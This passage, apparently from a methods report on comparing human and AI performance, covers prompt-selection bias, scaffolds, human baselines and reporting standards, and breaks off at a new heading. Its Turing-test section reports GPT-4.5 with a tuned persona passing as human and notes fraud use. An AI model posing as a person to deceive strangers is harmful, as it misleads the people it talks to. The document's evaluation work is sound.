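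3. *Let the model ask.* Say in the prompt that questions are allowed, and have the software wait for a reply. Set the same limit on questions for the people and the model.
4. *Keep a log.* Record each question word for word, who asked it, the answer, and how many test items the person or model had already completed.
5. *Offer every answer to both sides.* If a participant gets an answer, add it to the model's prompt. If a developer adds an explanation to the prompt after reading the model's errors, add it to the participants' instructions.

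Of these rules, evaluators are most likely to break the last by accident, because editing a prompt doesn't feel like answering a question. It is easy to follow during the pilot but much harder once the test has started, because the evaluator can rerun the model from the beginning with an extra sentence in its prompt but can't make 30 people forget the items they have already seen. There should therefore be no new answers once the test begins, and the helper should use only the sheet.

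The rule needs an exception when the test includes finding out what the client wants, as in AppSci-Bench, because giving either side answers to questions it didn't ask would remove that part of the test. Both sides should then have access to the same client with the same knowledge, and the log becomes part of the result. A client played by a language model may still answer the same question differently on different days, so a fixed sheet of answers is useful here too.

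A helper who works from an answer sheet is less useful than a good colleague, who would notice what is really confusing the person and explain it another way. Free conversation may be better for studying how well people can do with expert support, provided that the model gets it too.

### One ambiguous item

The sentence about Wilson's disease is a good test of the protocol. It describes the disease as a disorder "characterized by copper accumulation in the liver, brain, kidneys, and corneas". If participants and a model have to mark every disease in sentences like this, they have to decide whether to mark "copper accumulation".

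The official answer is no, because the guidelines exclude biological processes and copper building up in the liver sounds like one. But Kim and colleagues list "iron overload" among the terms counted in the same collection. The two are probably treated differently because MeSH has an entry for iron overload but not for copper accumulation. A careful reader could not work this out from the general rule.

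If the sentence is a development item, the problem is easy to fix. Say that a participant in the pilot asks about it, while the model marks the phrase without asking. The evaluator writes one answer for both: "Mark an abnormality only if it is on the attached list of disease terms. Iron overload is on the list, but copper accumulation is not." The answer and the list go into the participants' instructions and the model's prompt. The log would look like this:

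| Stage | What happened | Response | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Participant 4 asked whether copper accumulation is a disease | Answer 7, newly written | All later participants and the model |
| Pilot | The model marked "copper accumulation" | Answer 7 | The same |

The evaluator should then replace the sentence with another borderline case in any later comprehension check, because everyone now knows the answer to this one.

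Suppose that nobody noticed the problem in the pilot, the sentence is a test item, and participant 23 asks about it. The helper sends the standard reply and logs the question. Explaining the rule would reveal the answer to a scored question and give participant 23 an advantage over the 22 people who had already finished.

After the test, the evaluator can calculate both scores with and without the sentence. If the log contains similar questions about many other items, the instructions were too vague to support the comparison. The evaluator should then revise them and use the revised text to test new participants and rerun the model.

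## Choosing among prompts and scaffolds

An evaluator who revises a prompt a few times usually reports the score of the best version. This raises the model's score because the chosen prompt is probably better than a typical one, and probably also scored higher by chance on the items used to choose it. Human participants in the same study usually get the only set of instructions anyone wrote, so their scores don't get either advantage.

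### A persona for the Turing test

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, a person and a machine, and decides which one is the person. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games with 126 psychology students from their university and 158 paid participants from the recruitment website Prolific. Each person played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as interrogator and four as witness. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator took it for the human. If interrogators can't tell the difference, the win rate should be about 50%.

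Before these games, the researchers tried out five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. They kept the prompt that did best and the two best models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B. In the winning prompt, they told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They also tested both models with a plain prompt that left out this persona:

| Model and opponents | With the persona | Without it |
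|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 against Prolific workers | 76% | 42% |
| GPT-4.5 against students | 69% | 28% |
| LLaMa against Prolific workers | 65% | 47% |
| LLaMa against students | 45% | 26% |

Across both groups, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of games when its prompt included the chosen persona and in 36% when it did not. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 23%.

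The plain prompt stated the goal and included the instructions that the researchers had given to the human witnesses, a description of the chat interface, and news from after the model's training. It also covered things that the participants already had in common, such as the pay on Prolific or the psychology courses on offer that term. The persona prompt included all of this too, so the difference of 37 points comes from its advice about how to behave.

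Human witnesses apparently got no such advice. On the public website for the game, UC San Diego explains the time limit, the 300-character limit on messages and the rule that players take turns. The only sentence about the witness's task is "Your goal is to convince the Interrogator that you are a human." The participants in the study presumably saw much the same text. Side by side, the preparation looked like this:

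| | Human witnesses | Model without persona | Model with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and goal | Given | Given | Given |
| News, pay, courses | Known from daily life | Given | Given |
| Character and writing style | Their own | Left to the model | Given |
| Choice among versions | None reported | None reported | Best of five |

The first two rows are close to equal. In the third, the persona prompt fails the check suggested earlier for what belongs in a prompt, because a tip about how to seem human could also help a human witness.

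It is unclear what a human witness in the Turing test is supposed to do. Hill, in *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, points out that the large literature on the test has hardly discussed this person's instructions. They could be expected to answer personal questions or solve a sum that the interrogator sets, or they might be allowed to sulk and refuse to reply. A witness who tries to "act naturally" may give short, dull answers and lose.

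Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, but did not test it. The students are some evidence against a simple version of this idea, because they were already young, at 21 on average, and GPT-4.5 still beat them in 69% of games. But the students may not have used much slang with a stranger in a psychology experiment, and they had no way of knowing that interrogators would respond well to it. The Prolific workers were 39 on average, and some of them might have played a teenager badly.

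A later round of the study had a 15-minute limit. It used GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. With the same persona, GPT-5 won 59% of 150 games. The drop from 73% is hard to explain because the interrogators had more time, the model was different, and the researchers had chosen the prompt before GPT-5 was a candidate. A prompt chosen for GPT-5 might have done better. This round also had no plain prompt, so it can't show how much the persona contributed.

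### The model or the prompt writer

Jones and Bergen argue that a model that needs this prompt still passes the test, because every AI system needs some instructions from people, and ELIZA consists of little else. A language model with no prompt would fail for trivial reasons, such as admitting that it is an AI. Developers could also train the prompted behavior into a model, which wouldn't change the conclusion much. Jones and Bergen therefore see no real difference between crediting the model and crediting the person who wrote its prompt.

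Whether that is right depends on what the result is supposed to show. Suppose the question is whether a fraudster could use GPT-4.5 to pose as a person in a short chat. It doesn't matter who thought of the persona, because the fraudster can write one or copy one. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones describes prompting the models to this level as relatively easy. The study is good evidence that a fraudster could do this, and a test without the persona would have understated the danger.

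If the question is instead whether the model understands what makes someone seem human, the argument about a model with no prompt doesn't help, because the plain prompt was not empty. GPT-4.5 was told that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator, and it still won only 36% of its games. A person had to work out that a shy teenager would be more convincing. In the university's account, Bergen similarly distinguishes being able to appear human from being able to figure out what that takes. The paper also concedes that the plain prompt's failure is significant.

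Training the behaviour into the model would only move the work to an earlier stage, because someone would still have to decide what a convincing person sounds like and collect examples.

This distinction matters most for the headline that GPT-4.5 seems "more human than humans." The headline compares a model plus a prompt writer who tried five approaches with a person who got one sentence of instructions. It fairly describes what happened in the games, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4.5 would beat people who had received the same coaching. Of the four standards of equality described earlier, the study comes closest to meeting the real-use standard, at least if the real user wants to deceive strangers online.

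There is some evidence that the model's failure without a persona was less complete than the summary suggests. Against Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 with the plain prompt won 32 of 76 games, which can easily happen by chance if the true win rate is 50%. The students identified it as the AI much more reliably.

### What picking the best prompt does to a score

Any evaluator who tries several prompts can estimate how much the choice adds. Call the average score of all the prompts the evaluator might have written *m*. Some are better than others, so their true scores spread around *m* with a standard deviation *t*. The evaluator never sees the true scores, only the results on a limited number of items, which adds a sampling error with standard deviation *e*. If the two kinds of variation are independent, measured scores have a standard deviation of

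s = √(t² + e²)

If measured scores follow a normal distribution, each one equals *m* plus *s* times a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of *n* measured scores is then *m* plus *s* times the highest of *n* such draws:

expected best score = m + s × E(n)

Here E(n) is the average value of the highest of n draws. It is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. It rises slowly because, once one draw is high, most new draws are lower.

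Only part of this lead is real. When a prompt scores above average, on average the share of its lead that comes from its true quality is

t² ÷ (t² + e²)

and the rest is luck that won't recur on new items. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is the reason that a student with the top mark in one exam usually does a little worse in the next.

In an invented example, the average prompt scores 70% on a test, and the prompts' true scores have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The evaluator tries each prompt on a separate set of 200 items. The sampling error is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 200, or about 3.2 points, so measured scores have a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. The best of ten prompts is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations, or about 6.8 points, above average. True differences between prompts account for 9 ÷ 19.5, or 46%, of the variance in measured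 scores, so about 3.1 of the 6.8 points are real and 3.7 are luck.

| Prompts tried | Best score during selection | Same prompt on new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 75.1% | 72.4% |
| 10 | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 73.8% |

Trying twenty prompts instead of ten raises the reported score by 1.4 points, but raises the model's true score with the chosen prompt by only 0.7.

Running all the prompts on the same 200 items reduces the effect of luck. If those items happen to be easy, every prompt benefits, so the ease doesn't change which one scores highest. Suppose the chance errors in any two prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.6, because the prompts mostly get the same items right. The part of the error that differs between prompts then has a standard deviation of 3.2 × √0.4, about 2 points. The best of ten looks 5.6 points better than average, of which 3.8 are real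 and 1.8 are luck. Sharing items therefore also helps the evaluator choose a better prompt. The items may still be easier overall than the real test, which would raise all ten scores.

Testing the chosen prompt on fresh items removes the selection luck entirely, since those items had no influence on the choice. The real gain remains, as it should, because the prompt is better. But participants who worked from a single text had no chance of a similar gain.

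Evaluators could also test several drafts of the instructions for people and keep the best, but this would take many participants. Suppose people's scores on this test have a standard deviation of 14 points. The average score of 20 people then has a standard error of about 3.1 points, roughly the same as for one prompt on 200 items. Choosing the best of ten drafts with the same precision would take 200 participants, plus more for the test itself, while choosing among ten prompts for the model takes ten runs.

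### Checking the formula against real prompts

*Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), an earlier study, gives an idea of how well the formula works. Interrogators spoke to one witness at a time and decided whether it was human. The researchers built 45 machine witnesses that differed in model, prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The eight GPT-4 versions listed in the paper convinced the interrogator that they were human in 6%, 17%, 21%, 24%, 31%, 35%, 39% and 50% of games.

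Their average is 28% and their standard deviation is about 14 points. For eight draws, E(n) is 1.42, so the formula predicts that the best version should be about 20 points above average. The actual best, called Dragon, was 22 points above. Very little of that lead was luck, because Dragon's sampling error over 855 games was under 2 points.

Dragon played so many games because the software favoured versions that were doing well. This is an efficient way to find a good prompt, but it makes the bad ones look worse than they are, because a version with an unlucky start gets few more games in which to recover. The worst one played only 18 games and convinced one interrogator. Citing the range from 6% to 50% as the effect of prompting therefore probably exaggerates it a little at the lower end.

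Small changes had large and unpredictable effects. Dragon was a light revision of the version that reached 39%, with instructions to be less informal. Similar edits to other prompts didn't help, and Dragon's text at a lower temperature convinced interrogators in only 30% of 80 games. An evaluator who counts only the different texts would therefore undercount the attempts. A methods section may mention only five prompts, but five prompts at three temperatures with two scaffolds make 30 versions, for which E(n) is about 2.04.

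The human witnesses in that study convinced interrogators in 66% of games. Their instructions were also a single sentence about the goal, and they received no payment or reward. Some amused themselves by pretending to be a machine. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that this probably lowered the human score. While the games were running, the researchers kept improving how the machine witnesses handled typing delays, locations and time stamps. They mention no comparable changes for the human witnesses.

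The later study handled selection luck much better. The researchers chose the persona in an exploratory study, registered their hypotheses in advance and then ran new games with two groups of participants, so the 73% doesn't include any luck that helped the persona win the exploratory round. The comparison is still flawed because only one side had five attempts at its instructions.

The formula is only approximate, because evaluators don't draw prompts at random and scores near 0% or 100% don't follow a normal distribution. Each draft of a prompt usually builds on the last, so the drafts resemble each other and their scores vary less. But a good writer also learns from mistakes, so later drafts can score higher than the formula predicts. For a typical round of rewording on a test of medium difficulty, the estimate should still be good enough to show whether the choice of prompt could explain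 the difference between people's scores and a model's.

### How much wording matters now

How much this matters depends on *t*, the true spread between prompts. Researchers used to report very large spreads, much of which came from how they scored the answers.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 versions of the prompt that GPT-4o had paraphrased from the originals. The versions differed in wording, in how they asked for the answer and in details such as whether the options had letters or numbers. The researchers scored the answers with a rigid method, such as comparing the probabilities a model gave to the listed options or extracting an answer in a fixed format. They also asked another language model to score each response by whether it meant the same as the correct answer.

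One of the tests, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions and is unrelated to the grid puzzles. Under rigid scoring, Gemma-2 got between 25% and 90% of these questions right, depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points and the average was 90%. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average rank correlation between prompts rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

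People who checked samples of the answers mostly agreed with the judge, which suggests that it didn't produce this stability by leniently accepting wrong answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a careful scoring program that recognised equivalent expressions did as well as the judge, so the solution doesn't have to be another language model. The misformatted grids and boxed answers in earlier sections were similar cases.

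For questions with a definite answer, a spread of 0.5 points is reassuring, because the best of ten prompts then gains less than 1 point, which rarely matters in a comparison with people. But individual answers can change even when the average is stable. People checked 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, and found that for 48% of them at least one of the 12 wordings changed whether Gemma-2 was right. An evaluator who wants to know which questions people and models find hard should use several wordings.

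The models in this study are from 2024 and 2025, and most are small. The prompts were also only paraphrases, and none gave a strategy or a persona, so the result doesn't contradict the 37-point difference in the Turing test.

Prompt wording matters a great deal when a task has no single right answer, even for models from autumn 2026. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) had ten models describe imaginary creatures. Three other models judged ten features of each creature, such as how it moves and reproduces, and gave a point for each feature that differed in kind from Earth animals. A six-legged creature earns no point for movement because it still walks, but a creature that rolls does earn one. Features missing from the description earn no points.

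The basic prompt was "Imagine a creature that lives on an alien planet. Describe it in detail." The researchers wrote five other versions by hand that ask for nearly the same thing. For a typical pair of wordings, a model's average score differed by 1.21 points out of 10. These are some of the results:

| Model | Basic wording | Lowest of six wordings | Highest of six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
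| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 3.80 | 6.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 2.13 | 5.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 1.80 | 3.43 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 4.56 | 7.80 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 5.16 | 5.16 | 7.97 |

Each score for a new wording comes from only ten descriptions, so some of the variation is chance. But the version that began "Picture an organism that lives on a planet other than Earth" raised every model's score. The average over the ten models rose from 4.1 to 6.5. A likely reason is the word "organism", which can bring to mind a fungus or a microbe, while "creature" suggests an animal.

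The 100 human participants saw only the basic wording and scored 1.93, about 2.2 points below the average model on the same prompt. Replacing "creature" with "organism" and changing a few other words raised the models' scores by 2.4 points, slightly more than their lead over people. Nobody knows how people would have responded to that version. The lead would have stayed about the same if people had gained as much as the models, but they would have gained little if they already understood "creature" as any living thing.

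An explicit hint had a much larger effect. When the researchers asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, every model scored at least 8.68, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose to 9.82. Test-takers given the basic prompt have to guess that strangeness is what counts, so a person who invents a furry animal with two eyes may be able to imagine something stranger.

This also affects the study's feature-by-feature comparison, where the models' figures are averages over six tasks, including the one that explicitly asks for strangeness, while the human figures come from the basic prompt alone. The overall scores of 4.1 and 1.93 don't have this problem, but longer descriptions score higher, and people who are paid a fixed amount have little reason to write them. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen warn against treating their human sample as a final baseline.

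These results suggest, as a rough rule, that rewording the prompt now makes little difference when a question has a definite answer and the scoring accepts it in any reasonable form. But when the prompt determines what counts as a good response, as in creating alien creatures or acting as a convincing chat partner, changing a few words can affect the result as much as switching between a person and a model.

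### Scaffolds

Choosing a scaffold is like choosing a prompt, but the choice can affect scores much more. A new wording may add a point or two on a test with definite answers, while a scaffold can turn complete failure into near-perfect play, as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on one game in *ARC-AGI-3*. If five scaffolds have true scores that vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of them should be about 17 points above the average. Most of that gap would reflect real differences between the scaffolds, so testing on fresh items would hardly reduce it.

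In its 2024 guidelines on elicitation, METR treated this tuning as a normal part of testing a model for dangerous capabilities. It advised evaluators to develop the scaffold on tasks separate from the test tasks, and to examine why the model fails. Some failures are spurious, such as a command in the wrong format, and a little more work would probably fix them, while others reflect something the model can't do. When METR wrote this advice, models often had trouble using basic tools, which is less common now. Separating development tasks from test tasks is still as important, because someone who keeps fixing failures on the test will eventually build a scaffold that suits those tasks in particular.

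Evaluators rarely sort people's failures in the same way, yet a participant who overlooks an attached file or runs out of time because of a slow web page has also failed spuriously. An evaluator who reads the model's transcripts and repairs the scaffold can do the equivalent for people by watching recordings of a few pilot participants and repairing the web page. The foundation behind *ARC-AGI-3* revised its games in a similar way.

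People also have equivalents of the scaffold itself:

| For the model | For people |
|---|---|
| A file for notes | Paper, or a text box that stays on the screen |
| Permission to run code | A calculator or spreadsheet |
| A step in which it checks its answer | A reminder and extra time to check |
| Several attempts, with a vote on the answer | Several people, with a vote on the answer |
| A plan written in advance by the developer | A checklist written in advance by an expert |

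The last two rows are easy to overlook. If the software takes the most common answer from 20 runs, comparing the result with the average individual gives the model the advantage of combined answers, which people could also have had. A developer who builds the right order of steps into the scaffold has solved part of the problem for the model. Participants should get the same list of steps, or the evaluator should attribute the result to the model and its scaffold together.

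Some scaffolding only gives a model abilities that people already have, such as remembering what they did a minute ago, so the people in the comparison need no equivalent. The difficult cases are tools that also provide guidance, such as a notes file with preset headings for what the model should record.

### Doctors and GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, tested whether GPT-4 helps doctors diagnose written cases. The trial gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Access to GPT-4 made little difference. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without. In a secondary comparison, the researchers ran GPT-4 on its own with a tuned prompt, and it scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only the usual sources.

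The researchers developed the prompt for GPT-4 over several rounds, following established advice on prompt design. It was zero-shot but included the case and the questions. They told the doctors to put the quality of their answers ahead of finishing every case, and gave those with access to GPT-4 no specific training in prompting it.

The trial therefore contains two unequal comparisons. Doctors without GPT-4 worked from instructions that had no comparable tuning. Doctors with GPT-4 had the same model as the researchers but had to write their own prompts under time pressure. GPT-4 alone also outscored the doctors who were using it. Some of those doctors may have ignored good advice, but others may never have received it, because they asked a narrow question where the researchers had pasted in the whole case.

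The result is good evidence that GPT-4 with a well-prepared prompt could do these cases better than doctors working in the usual way for an hour. It is weaker evidence about what GPT-4 would add in a clinic, where nobody has spent several rounds preparing the prompt or the case. In any study with only six cases, a prompt may also be selected partly because it scored well by luck. Revising a prompt on the test cases can easily fit it to them, so readers should check whether it was drafted on different cases.

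### A fair way to choose

An evaluator who wants to try several prompts without favouring the model can do the following:

1. Decide beforehand how many versions to try for the model and for people, counting every combination of text, settings and scaffold.
2. Try all the model's versions on the same development items, and test the human drafts on new groups of people with those items.
3. Fix the scoring before choosing, so that a prompt doesn't win merely because its answers are easier for a program to read.
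4. Choose one version for each side and make no further changes.
5. Run both on test items that played no part in the choice.

Most studies lack the resources to test ten drafts of the instructions on people. If people see only one draft, the evaluator can compare their score with the model's average over all its prompts, because a single draft is, on average, no better than a typical one. This works only if the prompts are serious attempts, since a few deliberately bad ones would lower the model's average.

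The choice of score can decide the outcome. In the invented example with ten prompts, suppose that people worked from one set of instructions and scored 74%:

| Model score | Result against people's 74% |
|---|---|
| 76.8%, the best prompt on the items used to choose it | The model appears to win by almost 3 points |
| 73.1%, the same prompt on fresh items | People are ahead by about 1 point |
| 70.0%, the average over all ten prompts | People are ahead by 4 points |

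The 76.8% isn't a good estimate of any performance the model can repeat. The 73.1% is the right figure for someone who plans to use the chosen prompt. The 70% better matches how the people were prepared, and it supports the narrower claim that people with ordinary instructions outperform the model with an ordinary prompt.

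## Measuring and reporting the effect of unequal effort

The most direct way to find out how unequal effort affected a result is to test both people and the model at two levels of preparation. The basic level might be a page of instructions, and the extensive level might add eight worked examples with feedback. The evaluator can then compare four scores, or cells.

### The four-cell design

Here is an invented example, with scores in percent:

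| | Basic preparation | Extensive preparation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| People | 74 | 84 | 10 |

People lead by 4 points at either level. But a typical study would test only the well-prepared model and the barely prepared people, and report that the model is 6 points ahead. The size of the error is the amount that preparation would have helped the people:

prepared model − unprepared people = (prepared model − prepared people) + people's gain

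80 − 74 = (80 − 84) + 10

Preparation may also help one side more than the other. Suppose the model still scores 70 and 80, and people still score 74 with basic preparation:

| | People after extensive preparation | Lead at the basic level | Lead at the extensive level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation helps people more | 90 | People by 4 | People by 10 |
| Preparation helps the model more | 77 | People by 4 | Model by 3 |

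If people reach 90, the evaluator can still conclude that they do better at both levels, but can't give a general figure for their lead. If they reach only 77, neither side does better overall, and the evaluator can report that people do better with a page of instructions and the model does better after more preparation. The usual comparison would still be misleading, because it would show the model leading by 6 points instead of 3.

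A difference in gains may reflect the materials more than the test-takers. Examples written to fix a model's mistakes will probably help the model more than people. Scores near 100% also leave little room for improvement, so the side that starts higher may appear to benefit less.

All four cells should use the same test items and scoring. The model can take the test twice, but each level of preparation needs its own group of people, assigned at random.

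### How many people it takes

For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's scores, and δ is the smallest effect the evaluator wants to detect reliably. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, at which a preparation with no effect would appear to make a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ.

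If people's scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and better instructions add 10 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 144 ÷ 100, or 22.6. The evaluator needs about 23 people per group, 46 in all. Smaller effects take many more people:

| What the evaluator wants to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| People gain 10 points from preparation | 23 |
| People gain 5 points | 91 |
| People gain 3 points while the model gains 10 | 47 |
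| People lead the model by 4 points at one level | 71 |

The last two rows treat the model's scores as exact because the evaluator can rerun the model many times. Each comparison in the final row also needs only one group of people, which halves the number in the formula.

A study with 23 people per group could therefore show that the instructions matter but fail to detect the 4-point lead in the invented example. Its margin of error for each group's average would be about 5 points either way. Testing two groups of 71 for an hour would cost about $2,100 at the $15 an hour that Ying and colleagues paid their online participants, and far more with specialists.

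Adding people makes the result more precise for the items in the test, but showing that it holds for other items requires a test with more items and more varied ones.

### Which cells published studies fill

Hardly any study fills all four cells, and none seems to do so with enough people. Nakamura and colleagues come closest, with original and revised codebooks for classifying advice from Cold War crises. All 13 models used both codebooks. Each crowd worker used one, and only 10 workers had the original and 12 the revised version.

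The workers with the revised codebook disagreed with each other much less, but their agreement with the doctoral students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be due to chance. If workers' scores varied by 12 points, a comparison of groups this small could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more.

Other studies do not test both people and models at every level of effort. *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (2025) tested GPT-4o on recognising emotions from photographs of people's eyes, 50 times without examples and 50 times with ten. The examples made no significant difference. The human scores came from existing data, so the study does not show whether ten examples would have helped people.

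*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) varied the preparation given to models but not to people. Two models marked errors in texts with and without detailed guidelines and did worse without them, but all the people had a tutorial and a qualification test. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), 50 people at a live competition received instructions that matched the models' prompts. This is a fair comparison at one level of preparation, though the people played a graphical version of the game and the models played a text version.

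| Study | Model, basic | Model, extensive | People, basic | People, extensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 10 people | 12 people |
| *Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jones and Bergen | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *LLMs as Span Annotators* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* | Yes | No | Yes | No |
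| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Budak and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The missing cell is usually the one that needs a second group of people, as one would expect given the cost of recruiting them. In the dispute over nested grammar, Lampinen did not need to recruit anyone to add a score for a model that was given examples.

### When new participants are too expensive

An evaluator who can't afford another group can still do four things.

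*Researchers can also run the model with the instructions given to human participants.* This takes little work beyond adding a line about the answer format. In the invented example, they would report the model's 70 alongside its 80, showing that people lead when both have the same page of instructions. If a model leads even with the participants' instructions, prompt tuning can't explain its lead. But this test doesn't show how well people could do with more preparation.

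Evaluators should report a model's range of results over several prompts. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that restructuring a prompt's clauses moved a model's labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Replacing words with synonyms moved them by only 3 points, which could be chance. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) has a useful format for reporting such results, giving the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum accuracy over wordings that mean the same thing. If people's score of 74 lies between the model's minimum and maximum, the evaluator should not name a winner based on one prompt.

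People may be less sensitive than models to rewording. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced freelancers and five models rated AI-written answers under reworded versions of the same instructions. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.80 for people. For models, it was 0.89 when they repeated the task with one fixed prompt, but the average over reworded prompts was 0.40 in one part of the paper and 0.24 in another. Models were steadier on factual judgements, such as whether the evidence supported an answer.

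This is some reassurance about human scores that come from a single text, at least when the alternatives are paraphrases. It is not evidence about the effect of training people. Newer models may also be steadier. Subasic and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, but they measured how closely it agreed with GPT-4o, which doesn't show whether it is steadier.

Evaluators can test a small, well-instructed human group on a subset of the items, provided that they score the model on the same subset. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of models' awareness of themselves and their situation, gave 153 of its 14,381 questions to 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers. Even this subset could take each person up to five hours.

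With a standard deviation of 12 points, the average of 12 people has a margin of error of almost 8 points. Suppose 12 well-prepared people average 84. The model's 80 is well within the margin, so the ranking remains uncertain. But if the original 74 came from a large group, their 84 is good evidence that the 74 understated what people can do after preparation.

Evaluators can narrow the claim from "the model outperforms people" to "with a tuned prompt, the model scored 6 points higher than people who had one page of instructions". They can add that the lead would disappear if preparation improved people's scores by 6 points. An improvement of that size is plausible, since reading two worked solutions was associated with a 13-point improvement among the workers Doroudi and colleagues studied.

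Some evaluators leave out the human score. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, has no human pass rate. It argues that the rate would depend on the modellers' experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and that none of these has a standard setting. It instead estimates how long each task would take a person and how much expertise it demands. This avoids a misleading baseline, but the results can't show whether a model is better than a financial analyst.

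### What STREAM asks for

STREAM, the reporting standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, covers tests of whether models have knowledge or skills relevant to chemical and biological weapons. Much of it would suit other comparisons with people. It has a minimum requirement for each topic and further requirements for full credit:

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
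| Who the people were | Number and qualifications | How evaluators recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Human scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | Uncertainty, and important differences from the model's test |
| Conditions for people | Time allowed and resources such as internet access | Incentives, and how long people actually took |
| Elicitation of the model | Prompting, sampling, tools and scaffold | How evaluators designed the prompts, examples of them if possible, and limits on time or tokens |

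McCaslin and colleagues also recommend using a power calculation to choose the number of participants. Under STREAM, evaluators who have no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts.

However, for full credit under STREAM, evaluators must describe how they designed the model's prompt, but they aren't asked for the participants' instructions or how many drafts those instructions went through. Evaluators are supposed to mention any other test conditions that may have affected people's performance, which could include confusing instructions, but they may not know that the instructions were confusing. Publishing the instructions would let readers judge how clear they were.

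Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed. The best-documented test in each met this many of the applicable criteria at least partially:

- o3: 11 of 20
- Claude Opus 4: 11 of 23
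- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 5 of 19

None of the reports described elicitation in enough detail for full credit. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold such details because they are commercially valuable or could help attackers. They recommend that developers show the details to an independent third party, which could then publicly vouch for the work.

The Gemini report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. They note that the comparison on a virology test was unequal, because experts had to identify every correct option while the model had to choose only one answer.

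On the single-answer version, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Comparing the 59% with the experts' score would unfairly favor the model, because the experts took the harder version.

Reed and colleagues had all helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might judge some criteria differently. They sent their assessments to the three companies for comment. Their sample is too small and too old to show how companies report their tests now, and they had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

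### Auditing a published comparison

A reader can check most published comparisons in seven steps:

1. *Write down the claim.* Note which people, which model and which task it covers, and decide which standard of equality would support it. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, advice from Canada's innovation department, also puts a clear statement of the test's purpose first.
2. *Read both sets of instructions side by side.* Look for rules, hints or definitions that only one side received.
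3. *Fill in the effort record from what the paper reports.*
4. *Trace the items.* Find out which ones the researchers used to write, revise or choose the prompts and instructions.
5. *Check the human group.* Note its size, recruitment, pay and exclusions, and whether it answered the same items under the same scoring rules.
6. *Mark which of the four cells the study fills.* If one side had less preparation, calculate how much more preparation would have to help it to reverse the result.
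7. *Rewrite the claim so that it covers only those cells.*

Some problems are easy to recognise:

| Sign of trouble | What may have happened | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction text for people | People may have misunderstood the task | A comprehension check, or many participants failing the same items |
| A prompt chosen on test items | The model's score may include luck | A score on fresh items, or the average over all prompts |
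| Examples on one side only | One side may have learned the answer format or labelling rules | A score for that side without the examples |

These signs can also point to an advantage for people, as when He and colleagues used the correct answers to pick the best way of combining crowd labels. None of these signs proves that a result is wrong. Choosing the best of five similar prompts is unlikely to explain a 30-point lead, but it could easily explain a 3-point one.

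### An audit of a 2026 claim

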